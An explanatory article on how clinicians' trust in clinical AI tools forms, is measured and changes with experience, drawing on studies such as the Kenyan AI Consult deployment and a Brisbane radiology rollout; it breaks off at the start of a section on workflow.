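# How healthcare staff come to trust or reject clinical AI tools

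## What it means to trust a clinical AI tool

Trust in clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is the willingness of healthcare staff to rely on AI software when its errors could harm a patient. Research on the subject grew out of studies of how pilots, ships' crews and factory operators deal with automatic systems, and ethicists and sociologists of medicine have since contributed. Trust matters to hospitals because staff use some tools and ignore others, and a tool's accuracy explains only part of the difference.

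Developers trained most of these tools on large collections of past cases. Image readers mark or measure findings on X-rays, scans and tissue slides. BoneXpert, for example, estimates a child's bone age from a hand radiograph. Early-warning systems check patient records for signs of deterioration. One of them, Sepsis Watch, detects signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its primary users are nurses, according to *Trust in Clinical AI* (Browne, Bakker and colleagues, 2022). Language-model advisers, which use the same technology as ChatGPT, answer questions about a diagnosis or treatment in ordinary prose. Note-writing tools draft the record of a consultation from its audio. Any software that gives staff warnings, predictions or advice about a particular patient is a clinical decision support system, though the term usually excludes note-writing tools.

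The tools differ in their domain of use, such as radiology, nursing or primary care. They also differ in application specificity, which is how closely a tool, and the trust staff place in it, are tied to one defined task. BoneXpert is highly specific because it does only one task, whereas a language model responds to almost any request a doctor types.

### Trust, reliance and their neighbours

One night on a surgical ward, an early-warning system flags a patient for possible sepsis. He had bowel surgery two days ago. His temperature is slightly up, but his blood pressure is normal and he says he feels all right. His nurse pages the doctor. If the warning is false, he may get blood tests and antibiotics he does not need while another patient waits. But if she dismissed a true warning, he would lose hours in which treatment works best.

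Reliance is what users do with a tool's output, whether they follow it, check it or ignore it. An observer could not tell from this behaviour whether a user trusts the tool. Trust is the user's willingness to depend on the tool, knowing that a mistake could hurt a patient. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the tool, and of the people who run it, that justify depending on it. Acceptance is a user's willingness to use the tool, with or without trust. Adoption is actual, recorded use across a group of staff or an organisation, which a manager could see in the system's logs.

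Staff can adopt and rely on a tool without trusting it. Suppose hospital policy requires nurses to page a doctor within half an hour of every alert. The logs will then show near-complete adoption and constant reliance, even if every nurse on the ward thinks the system is useless. *Between map and maze* (Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 82 publications on trust in healthcare AI, describes work on people who distrust an AI system but rely on it because they have no alternative.

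Lee and See observed in *Trust in automation* (2004) that an operator may also trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on. A nurse who likes having the warnings on her screen as an extra prompt, but examines the patient before acting on any of them, accepts the tool without trusting it. Staff who have adopted a tool can be cautious in the same way. BoneXpert's makers meant it to automate the rating of bone age, but Browne and colleagues report that 82% of the radiologists who use it still assess the images themselves to some degree.

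Trust and trustworthiness are also separable, and a person's reasons matter as well as the result. Starke and Ienca, in *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, set out eight combinations, based on whether a person trusts the system, whether the system deserves trust, and whether the person's reason is good. Most of the eight go wrong. Someone who trusts a well-tested system only because it is convenient will come to no harm this time, but would trust a bad system for the same reason. Someone who starts trusting an untrustworthy system after seeing it give one recommendation in line with the guidelines has some reason to, but is still in danger.

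### What a tool's accuracy means at the bedside

Whether the nurse should rely on the warning depends partly on four quantities. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Prevalence is the share of monitored patients who have the condition. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, and it depends on the other three.

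The share of a tool's alerts that are correct, called its positive predictive value, depends strongly on how common the condition is. Suppose a sepsis tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. On a ward where 20 of 1,000 patients (2%) have sepsis, it correctly flags 18 of them and falsely flags 98 of the other 980, so about 16% of its 116 alerts are correct. On a unit where 10% of patients have sepsis, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, produces 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 50% are correct. A ward nurse who expects most alerts to be wrong and a colleague on the other unit who expects half to be right would both have roughly accurate expectations.

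An alert can be useful even when its positive predictive value is low. On the ward, 2 of the 884 patients the tool does not flag have sepsis, so a flagged patient is almost seventy times as likely to have it as an unflagged one. An alert that is wrong five times out of six can still justify paging a clinician at night if a false alarm does little harm and a missed case does a great deal.

A tool's sensitivity and specificity can shift when patients or machines differ from those in the original tests. Local validation checks for this by testing the tool on the patients and equipment of the site that will use it, and clinicians ask for it unprompted. In an interview study, *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), a senior cardiologist wanted proof that a tool works safely "in our patients and in our hospital".

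### Lee and See on trust in automation

Much of the later research starts from Lee and See, engineers at the University of Iowa who wrote for the designers of cockpits and control rooms. They had seen people trust automation too much and too little. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost any benefit they might have brought.

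Lee and See (2004) define trust as the "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. They draw on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, for whom beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, and reliance is the behaviour. Workload, users' confidence in their own skill and the effort of using the system also affect reliance, so trust guides it without determining it. Other researchers follow Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 work on organisations and define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which places it slightly closer to action. The difference is hardly noticeable at the bedside but shows more in questionnaires, where people can answer a question about trust differently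 from one about what they intend to do.

Trust is based on information about a tool's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the tool does, such as how often its alerts have been right for the nurse. Process is how it works, including which signs the algorithm uses and whether they make sense after surgery. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the nurse is using it for that. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. A nurse who trusts the tool only because of a run of good alerts has no other reason to trust it after a bad one.

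Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the tool is for the case at hand. Trusting a tool more than its abilities warrant can lead to over-reliance, which means following it when it is wrong, while trusting it too little can lead to under-reliance, which means rejecting it when it is right. Besides the right average level of trust, Lee and See ask for resolution, meaning that large differences in capability should produce large differences in trust. They also ask for specificity (unrelated to the statistical term), meaning that trust should attach to particular functions and moments rather than to the system as a whole. For example, the nurse would ideally trust the sepsis alert less in the first day after an operation, when surgery alone can raise a patient's temperature.

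Clinicians' trust in AI can look well calibrated across a group even when individual clinicians' trust is not. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review, found signs that experienced clinicians trust AI advice less than juniors do, which is sensible because juniors have more to gain from it. But clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

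Piehl and colleagues object more fundamentally that calibrating trust requires a stable level of trustworthiness to compare it against, and they ask who decides how much trust is appropriate. This objection is strong when a tool suggests treatments on which good specialists disagree. It is weaker for a tool that looks for fractures, because a later scan can show whether the tool was right, but even there somebody has had to choose how many missed fractures to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

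### Where a person's trust comes from

Two nurses who see the same alert can differ in how much they trust it before either has looked at the patient. In a 2015 review of experiments on automation, Hoff and Bashir sorted the reasons into three layers, which Browne and colleagues apply to clinical AI. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on external circumstances, such as task difficulty, workload and the team, and internal ones, such as mood, expertise and available attention. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the system. Part of it exists before first use, and the rest changes as the person works with the tool. The situational layer includes much of the user environment, which is the workload, software, alerts, colleagues and rules that surround staff when they use a tool.

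A person can be inclined to trust automation without being gullible. Lee and See discuss an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that measured people's complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on the complacency scale caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as an idea worth testing, that trusting people may adjust better to what a system can and cannot do.

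Alonso, Astobiza and Ortega Lozano (2025), in *AI-mediated healthcare and trust*, group the concepts around trust by whether they belong to the user (motivation, past experience, readiness to trust), the tool (accuracy, reliability, robustness) or the relation between the two (responsibility, accountability, shared values). They leave out controllability, transparency and security because, in their view, trust means accepting some uncertainty, and a user in full control doesn't need to trust. To make the scheme usable in experiments, they add seven factors: the AI's function, the nature of its output, the disease, the treatment, the professional's disposition, the form in which the AI appears, and the context. Function matters because users may well trust an AI's diagnoses fully and its prognoses not at all, which would be an odd way to trust a doctor. The paper proposes these seven factors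 but doesn't measure how strongly any of them affects trust.

Research on information systems instead asked what makes people use software. Fred Davis's technology acceptance model of 1989 predicts the intention to use a system from two beliefs, that it will be useful and that it will be easy to use. The unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT), which Venkatesh and colleagues published in 2003, keeps both under new names. It adds social influence, the sense that people who matter think one should use the system, and facilitating conditions such as training and technical support. On the night shift, the relevant factors would be whether the nurse finds the alerts helpful and easy to read, what her senior colleagues think of them, and whether she can reach technical support when the screen freezes. Neither original model includes trust or the harm an error could do to a third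 person. Both predict how much people use a system, but not whether they use it when it is right. Later researchers have added trust. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025), a rapid review, lists a Chinese study that put social influence and trust in the computer into one chain leading to healthcare workers' intention to adopt AI-assisted diagnosis.

### How researchers measure trust

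Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers infer it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) groups the methods into self-report, behavioural and physiological measures. For clinical tools, the main methods are questionnaires, interviews, usage logs and counts of how often clinicians agree with the tool's advice.

Questionnaires are cheap and easy to compare, but Kohn and colleagues warn that a single score misses how trust changes with time and context, and that newcomers to the field too often write their own questions without validating them. Interviews capture some of what the score misses. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute care, a nurse said "I only trust AI 50%" and added that this meant still going through the reasoning personally. That would be a middling score on a scale,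 but in practice it means checking every output.

Usage logs cannot distinguish staff who use a tool willingly from those who use it because they were told to. Agreement with a tool's advice is also a flawed measure of trust, because a doctor who had already reached the same diagnosis agrees without having depended on the tool. Browne and colleagues note that some researchers use "reliance" only for asking a system for its recommendation and "compliance" for following it, so two studies of reliance may have measured different behaviors.

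Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, compared clinicians' ratings of AI advice with their decisions to accept or reject it, and found that the two measures disagreed. They gave 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians 21 short fictional cases each, with a diagnosis and a recommendation from a language model. Ten recommendations were correct and eleven were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one and rated it on three seven-point questions before learning whether it was correct. They rated wrong advice lower than correct advice, by about 0.8 of a point after statistical adjustment, but still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748).

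A hospital with only the questionnaire would have concluded that its staff could spot bad advice. The gap between the questionnaire scores and participants' behaviour is more striking because one of the three questions asked how likely they were to act on the recommendation, which should have brought the scores closer to behaviour. The 50% figure is not an estimate of what happens on a ward, because the participants came from a paid online panel, nobody checked their licences, they had only a yes-or-no choice, and the tool was wrong more often than right.

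Self-reported trust is still informative, because trust and similar attitudes consistently predicted whether clinicians accepted AI recommendations in the studies reviewed in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Of the 57 studies in another scoping review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), 28 reported greater self-reported trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, and 11 documented a favourable change in clinicians' behaviour. This difference may be partly because few studies recorded behaviour at all.

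### Competing concepts, and whether trust is the right word

Measures also disagree because researchers mean different things by trust. Piehl and colleagues searched six databases and sorted 82 publications about healthcare professionals into overlapping groups, according to the concept of trust each one uses. Thirty treat trust as the result of a system meeting principles such as explainability or validation. Twelve treat it as a belief about the system, and 19 as an attitude of the user. Seven divide it into two kinds, such as rational and emotional trust. Eleven treat it as a mechanism that lets people act under uncertainty, and 15 as something that develops through relations among staff, institutions and developers. By the reviewers' count, 66 of the 82 leave out the social and organisational system around the tool.

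That omission matters for a hospital that buys a tool because it meets a list of principles. The list can help the hospital judge whether the tool is trustworthy, but staff may still hesitate to rely on it if its advice clashes with their clinical sense or their routines. The count needs some caution because one researcher did most of the screening, and the review excluded papers on trust purely between people, which may have made the relational group smaller. There is still no agreed definition of trust, and an international panel has looked for common ground in Starke, Gille and colleagues, *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (2025).

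Some philosophers think "trust" is the wrong word for clinical AI tools. Alonso and colleagues set out Hatherley's argument that trust takes more than an expectation of reliability. Trusting someone means believing in their goodwill, and it brings a moral responsibility that nobody can transfer to a machine. On this view, staff can rely on an early-warning system as they would on a thermometer, but they cannot trust it, because it cannot betray them as a colleague who hides a mistake can. The argument matters in practice because talk of "trustworthy AI" can draw attention away from the developers and managers who have motives and can answer for harm. Starke and Ienca report that critics of the phrase call this ethics-washing.

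The best reply drops the requirement of goodwill and keeps the rest of the concept of trust. Nickel, whose account Starke and Ienca adopt, describes trust in medical AI as giving it discretionary authority, that is, letting it settle a medically important question. A nurse gives a tool this authority by paging the doctor on the basis of its alert alone, but not by examining the patient before paging, although the word "reliance" covers both cases. Durán and Jongsma add that verification and validation methods, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge can justify such trust even when nobody can see inside the system. Lee and See grant that automation has no motives of its own but point out that it embodies its designers' intentions.

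Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, others to what they believed was another operator but was in fact the same controller. Trust was more closely linked to the decision to hand over control for the machine than for the supposed human. The decision also depended on how trustworthy participants thought they appeared to others, but only with the supposed human. The experiment partly supports both sides, because trust in the psychologists' sense explains how people treat machines but lacks the mutual regard that Hatherley's side has in mind.

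Alonso and colleagues prefer the term "AI-mediated trust". They argue that even if it is improper to speak of trusting an AI, a new tool changes the trust among doctors, nurses, patients and institutions. For example, a nurse who pages a doctor in the middle of the night because of an alert is also asking that doctor to trust her judgement of the alert.

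## How experience with a tool raises or lowers trust

If a nurse pages a doctor about a sepsis alert and the patient's tests come back normal, she will probably take the next alert a little less seriously. This kind of learning has four steps: she starts with an expectation of the tool, sees its output, checks that output against what she knows or later finds out, and revises her expectation before the next output.

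Staff's first expectations of a tool often come from something other than the tool itself. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes interviews with clinicians at an online clinic in Denmark that was piloting a screening model. Earlier good experiences with AI had shaped their first impressions of the model. They then worked out what its outputs meant and weighed the risk of acting on them before deciding when to rely on it.

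### What users check a tool against

Some outputs, such as AI-drafted notes, are easy to check. The doctor was in the room during the consultation, so they can see at once what is missing and judge the accuracy of almost every note. Clinicians in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* described routinely checking notes this way, and one still reviewed every note for mistakes, missing details and dates.

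Warnings and predictions are much harder to check. Suppose the doctor gives antibiotics after the alert and the patient recovers. The drugs may have stopped an infection, or the patient may never have had one. If the nurse dismisses the alert, her shift may end before the outcome is clear, and perhaps nobody will connect it with the alert. Staff therefore often never learn the outcome of advice they ignored, and those who stop looking at a tool no longer see evidence that could change their minds about it.

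When the outcome is unknown, clinicians tend to check a tool's output against their own judgement. One of the doctors interviewed for *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* found a chest X-ray tool "largely credible" because its results matched what doctors expected. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of radiologists who read scans remotely, 33 of 65 trusted the tool's output when it agreed with their own reading, but only 2 trusted it when it conflicted.

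Experts who are usually right can sensibly judge a tool by how often it agrees with them, but this test doesn't measure what the tool adds. If the tool finds a bleed that the radiologist missed, the finding will look like a false alarm unless the radiologist goes back to the scan. If the tool and the radiologist make the same mistake, their agreement will make the tool seem more accurate.

### A simple model of changing trust

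Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, put this learning process into a formula for people who work with robots. Trust, T, runs from 0 to 1:

T = (a + w·s) / (a + b + w·s + v·f)

Here s is the number of successes the user has seen and f the number of failures. The weights w and v set how much each success and each failure counts. The values a and b set the user's starting expectation, and work like good and bad experiences from before the first case. In the full model, trust is a probability distribution (a Beta distribution), and T is its average.

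Suppose a nurse starts out undecided, with a = b = 2, so T = 0.50. Each success counts once (w = 1) and each failure three times (v = 3). After 18 successes and 2 failures, T = (2 + 18) / (2 + 2 + 18 + 6) = 20/28, or 0.71. If failures counted the same as successes, T would be 20/24, or 0.83. These values are illustrative and do not come from clinical data.

The formula reflects three earlier findings about trust in automation: it depends on its previous level, failures usually move it more than successes, and it stabilizes with repeated use. The order of successes and failures affects the size of each change but not the final level of trust. A failure on the very first case would lower the nurse's trust from 0.50 to 0.29. After 18 straight successes, the same failure would lower it from 0.91 to 0.80. If the tool continued to be right 90% of the time, her trust would eventually settle at 0.75,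 because each failure would still count three times as much as a success.

Trust depends heavily on which results the user counts as successes and failures, and few people notice when a tool correctly gives no alert. On the ward described earlier, a sepsis tool produces 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients. A nurse who learns only from the alerts has seen 18 successes and 98 failures, which puts her trust at 0.06 with the same weights. If she also counted the 882 patients without sepsis whom the tool did not flag, and the 2 cases it missed, her trust would be 0.75, even though the tool's accuracy is the same.

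Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who ran a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. The drones' threat detection was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The researchers predicted each person's ratings from the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings, and one further rating every ten trials. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most participants, failures affected trust more than successes did. But some people's trust swung widely from trial to trial, and four reported very low trust almost throughout, regardless of how the drones performed.

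The experiment lasted about an hour. The model assumes that users learn immediately whether each output was right and that the machine's reliability never changes, but hospital staff can rarely count on either.

The model does not seem to have been tested on clinicians. The closest analysis is in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), which reports experiments with both doctors and laypeople but does not specify whether the users in this analysis were doctors. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five other ways of estimating a user's trust from past cases, such as the AI's accuracy over the last five cases. The estimates correlated only moderately with the trust that users reported (0.25 to 0.51) and poorly identified moments of very high or very low trust. A tool's track record evidently explains part of a person's trust, but a hospital could not use it to work out how much a particular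 doctor trusts the tool today.

### Studies that measured the same clinicians repeatedly

Most research on clinicians' trust measures it only once. A few recent experiments measured it several times in the same people, which makes it possible to see how trust changes.

In Srinivasan and Thomason's main experiment with doctors, 20 participants each worked through 30 written cases. In each case, they chose a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's suggestion and stated confidence, and chose again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right in about 71% of cases, close to the 74% that doctors got right alone.

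Doctors' reported trust after one case was related to what they did in the next. When they initially disagreed with the AI and their trust was high, they switched to its wrong diagnoses 26% of the time, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Because the researchers pooled all the doctors' cases, a doctor who distrusted the AI throughout supplied many of the low-trust cases. Part of the difference may therefore reflect differences between doctors rather than changes in any one doctor's trust.

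The experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, described earlier, also tracked trust from case to case. Each participant worked through one of two series of cases, both of which began with four correct recommendations. In series A, average trust on a seven-point scale rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over those four cases, dropped to 3.56 at the first wrong recommendation and ended at 3.21. In series B, it started at 4.80, fell to 3.54 at the same point and ended at 4.32.

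Participants gave each rating before they learned whether that recommendation was correct, so the drop at the fifth case must reflect how the advice looked to them rather than a reaction to learning it was wrong. Participants who had rated the previous recommendation one point higher rated the current one about 0.27 points higher, after adjustment for whether it was correct. This suggests indirectly that experience affects trust, but Choudhury and colleagues caution that some people may simply give high ratings throughout. Across the whole sequence, trust declined in series A and stayed flat in series B, although the AI was wrong in 11 of 21 cases in both. The series contained different cases, and only series B had a time limit, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

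In another experiment, reported in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and student radiographers lost some trust in the AI. Each was meant to assess three sets of images with AI feedback. On a scale from 0 to 5, the radiographers' average trust was 3.9 before they saw any feedback, 3.0 during the task and 3.2 at the end. The students' average fell from 4.1 to 3.5 and then to 3.4. The number of radiographers who gave a rating fell from 40 to 34, so their averages do not cover exactly the same people.

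*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also cites studies in which trust collapsed after users saw errors, even though the system was performing within its expected limits. One explanation is that people start with expectations no tool could meet. However, the experiments showed users many errors in one sitting, and users have good reason to lose trust in an AI that is wrong in 29% or 52% of cases. None of these studies followed clinicians through months of ordinary work.

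### Clinicians expect trust to grow with use

Before using a tool, clinicians tend to say that trust has to be earned over time. A cardiologist in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* wanted proof from his own hospital and said he would not fully trust a tool immediately. An intensive care doctor in *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* expected to have to build a relationship with a note-writing tool, in which doctor and tool would learn about each other.

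In *Clinician Preimplementation Perspectives of a Decision-Support Tool*, Matthiesen, Diederichsen and colleagues (2021) studied a tool in Copenhagen for patients with an implanted defibrillator, a device that detects dangerous heart rhythms and treats them, with a shock if necessary. The tool estimates the risk of such a rhythm within the next 30 days. Seven heart-rhythm specialists each reviewed five past cases, first without the prediction and then with it. The prediction changed the specialist's decision in only 1 of the 35 reviews, but in 23 the specialist agreed that it had supported the decision.

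One specialist predicted that he would read through the data himself for the first two months, but "in month 3, I will look at the output alone". Another wanted to see the tool confirm the team's decisions in enough cases before he would feel comfortable with colleagues relying on it. Some also wanted published trials or outside validation, which would let them learn from other people's experience.

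The same team had, however, already tried OptiVol, an alarm for fluid build-up in heart patients, and dropped it because it gave too many false positives. One specialist remarked that you only discover such problems by working with a tool. Matthiesen and colleagues recorded a prediction that trust would grow and a recollection of losing it, but they did not observe either change. The predicted pattern is also risky, because a doctor who checks everything for two months and nothing in the third will have little chance of noticing if the tool gets worse in the fourth.

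### Rising use in Kenya

Clinicians took up an AI tool gradually in a large deployment in Kenya at Penda Health, a private company that runs 16 outpatient clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu County. Clinical officers, who have a degree in clinical work but are not doctors, provide much of the care there. In 2024 the company's record system had a button called AI Consult, which sent the notes of the current visit, without the patient's identity, to the language model GPT-4. The clinician could ask for a short summary of advice, a longer consultation or a treatment plan.

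Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed the logs of all 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024. Clinicians used AI Consult in 56,050 of them (21.7%), and its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over the period. Clinicians could ask for advice more than once in a visit, and their monthly requests rose from 1,871 in February to 20,085 in September. Requests dipped slightly in April, and most of the growth came after May. The tool hardly changed during this time. The only addition was a prompt in September that gave feedback on the quality of notes, which hardly anyone used.

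Interviews and group discussions with 42 staff at eight of the clinics suggest that trust grew too. Seven clinicians recalled being sceptical or afraid at first, partly because they thought the tool might replace them. Obong'o and colleagues report that confidence grew with training, peer support and improvements in usability, which they think probably explains the rise in use. However, the interviews took place after the period covered by the logs, and nobody had measured staff's doubts at the time, so the evidence for those doubts relies on memory.

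The logs are good evidence that staff adopted the tool, but they fit several explanations. They recorded the clinic, the date and the type of advice requested, but not which clinician made the request, so the same curve could come from a few early users becoming more confident or from more clinicians trying the tool for the first time. Staff also had a lot of help. One clinician described more than three training sessions, led first by physicians and then by the IT team. Obong'o and colleagues list clinical champions, staff members who promote a tool, among the conditions for success. They do not describe whether managers pressed staff to use it, and there was no clinic without the training for comparison.

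Pressing the button is also a weak sign of dependence on the tool. It shows that a clinician wanted to see the advice, but the logs do not record whether anyone followed it. Ten interviewees used the tool only occasionally, often to confirm a decision they had already made, six kept it for complex or ambiguous cases, and eight valued it for learning. All of these people accept the tool, though some may trust it very little.

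Clinicians rated 31% of the tool's outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. This is less impressive than it looks, because there is no record of what they thought of the other 69%. In interviews, the same workforce described errors that barely show up in the ratings. The tool recommended drugs that are not available in Kenya, departed from national guidance on fluids for dehydrated patients, and classed a local cough syrup as an antibiotic. Perhaps clinicians gave a thumbs up to advice that was useful overall, or didn't rate outputs when something was wrong.

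Trust in the tool probably grew at Penda Health. Clinicians had to request its advice each time, and they did so in almost half of all visits, which would be unlikely if they thought it worthless. (The company later redesigned the tool to depend less on requests.) But the study cannot separate the effect of experience from that of training and encouragement, and it measured use far better than trust.

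### False positives in Brisbane

A hospital in Brisbane, Australia, had a worse experience when its radiology department introduced a commercial tool that marks possible abnormalities on chest CT scans. The tool had regulatory approval, and four radiologists who tried it in 2021 had liked it. For *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology*, Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) held 43 interviews with consultant radiologists, registrars (doctors training in radiology) and radiographers in the year before the rollout, during its first eight weeks, and in the year after.

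The researchers organised the interviews with the NASSS framework (non-adoption, abandonment, scale-up, spread and sustainability), which Greenhalgh and colleagues devised to explain why health technologies so often fail to become established. It has seven domains: the medical condition, the technology, its value, the people who adopt it, the organisation, the wider system, and how the technology becomes embedded and adapts over time. The seventh matters most for learning, but earlier research had almost nothing on it. Kuo, Freethy and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, sorted the findings of 44 qualitative studies into the same framework, and none fell into that domain.

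Before the rollout, the Brisbane staff were cautious but willing to try the tool. One registrar thought it would be "almost negligent not to look at it". Consultants hoped it would take some work off the registrars, although one who knew similar products worried about spending all day on marginal findings.

As feared, the tool produced large numbers of extra images during the rollout and marked things that were not abnormal. A registrar called its method "a splatter approach". Staff had been given little preparation, and one registrar remembered a single meeting announcing the tool. A year later, staff were still complaining about false positives, and one consultant described the tool circling faecal matter in the bowel.

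By then, some radiologists had found a limited use for the tool. They read the scan themselves, then used the tool's marks as a check on complex cases with many findings. One consultant usually wrote the report before looking at the tool's output and rarely changed the report afterwards. Others ignored the tool completely. A senior consultant compared it to a registrar "with clever ideas, but they're all wrong". In terms of the four learning steps, the radiologists who used the tool as a check had revised their expectations and limited it to a task in which its false alarms mattered less.

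Naicker and colleagues also counted every barrier and enabler (anything that helped adoption) mentioned in the interviews. The raw counts make it look as if problems increased after the rollout, but the number of interviews differed between phases. The table therefore includes averages per interview, calculated here by dividing the published counts by the number of interviews.

| | Before rollout | During rollout | After rollout |
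|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 16 | 9 | 18 |
| Barriers | 56 | 55 | 82 |
| Barriers per interview | 3.5 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| Enablers | 18 | 14 | 33 |
| Enablers per interview | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Share of barriers that concerned the technology | 21% | 56% | 50% |

The number of barriers mentioned per interview peaked during the rollout and then fell, while the number of enablers rose slowly. The shares in the last row are safer to compare because they do not depend on the number of people interviewed. They show that complaints shifted from the organisation, which accounted for 46% of barriers before the rollout, to the tool itself. But the interviewer asked different people different questions, so none of these figures measures trust directly.

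Only nine people gave more than one interview, because staff rotated and shifts changed, so the study follows a department more than individuals. A registrar who arrived after the rollout had no early goodwill to lose, and a consultant who had given up on the tool may have been less willing to talk about it. But the general course of events is believable, because several interviewees described how their own habits changed and linked the change to false positives.

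Preparation may explain why the Kenyan clinicians and the Brisbane radiologists responded differently, but the two studies are too dissimilar to show that it does. The Kenyan clinicians had repeated training and could ignore the tool until they wanted it, whereas the Brisbane radiologists had little training and extra images to look through. The tools and tasks also had little in common, and the studies collected different evidence. Obong'o and colleagues had detailed logs but no interviews from before the period they studied, while Naicker and colleagues had early interviews but no logs. Staff may use a tool every day and still have complaints about it, so complaints at one site can't be compared directly with use at the other.

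### Recovery after a failure or a software update

If failures weigh more than successes, lost trust takes a long time to rebuild. In the worked example, a nurse who had seen 18 successes and no failures had a trust of 0.91, and one failure cut it to 0.80. With the same weights, she would need 30 more successes in a row to get back to 0.91, compared with 10 if failures and successes weighed the same. If she used the tool twice a week, that would take 15 weeks instead of 5.

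Few studies have measured whether clinicians' trust recovers after a tool makes errors. In Choudhury and colleagues' series B, average trust was higher at the end (4.32) than at the first wrong recommendation (3.54), but the cases were different, so this may not be recovery. The participants' decisions are more informative. When both series returned to a correct recommendation at the seventeenth case, 53 of the 68 participants accepted it, even though they had seen many errors by then. The radiographers' trust rose slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2, but this is too small a change to support a conclusion, given how many of them dropped out.

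Choudhury and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues in which trust in an automated system sometimes kept falling while the system's reliability was improving. Something similar may have happened in Brisbane. Naicker and colleagues conclude that early mistrust persisted there even after the tool improved, and that first impressions shaped later use. In Guo and Yang's formula, by contrast, an early failure lowers final trust no more than a late one does. The formula also assumes that the user sees every result, but a radiologist who has stopped opening the tool's images will not notice that they have improved.

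The Brisbane evidence for lasting mistrust is weaker than it first appears, though. Some technical problems eased, including trouble connecting the tool to other hospital software, but interviewees still complained about accuracy and speed a year later. Their continuing distrust may have been a fair judgement of a tool that still made many mistakes, rather than a lasting effect of the early problems. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare the same users' views before and after a tool clearly improved.

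Research on patients offers a comparison, though it may not apply to staff. Two of the studies in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* found that patients think humans can learn from mistakes in a way that AI systems cannot, which makes trust in the systems harder to repair. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, a study of online health consultations, found that practical information helped to restore trust when the AI doctor took the blame for a failure, while emotional support worked better when it blamed outside causes. A hospital radiologist is likely to care more about whether the supplier has fixed the fault.

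An update can fix a tool's faults or introduce new ones. Either way, it makes users' past experience less relevant, because that experience was with a different version. Suppose a nurse has seen 180 successes and 20 failures. With the same weights as before, her trust is 0.75. An update then makes the tool much worse, and it fails in 10 of the next 20 cases. Her trust falls only to 0.68, because the 200 earlier cases outweigh the 20 recent ones. A new colleague who saw only those 20 cases would be at 0.27, much closer to the 0.25 at which trust in a tool with that error rate would eventually settle. If an update instead improves a tool, users who have long seen it perform badly will be slow to notice, and new staff will judge it more accurately.

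Experienced users therefore need to know when a tool has changed and whether its past record still applies. Naicker and colleagues recommend regular reports on faults and fixes, and a trial period in "shadow mode", in which the tool processes real scans but does not yet influence care. They propose this trial before staff first use a tool. Repeating it before a major update would let the hospital compare the new version's errors with the old one's, so that staff do not have to discover them while treating patients.

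## How workflow, alerts and time pressure affect acceptance

A nurse may trust the same sepsis algorithm more or less depending on how and when its warnings reach her. A warning can be a coloured dot beside the patient's name or a pop-up that blocks the chart until she dismisses it. It can appear while she is at the bedside or an hour after the doctor has settled on another diagnosis.

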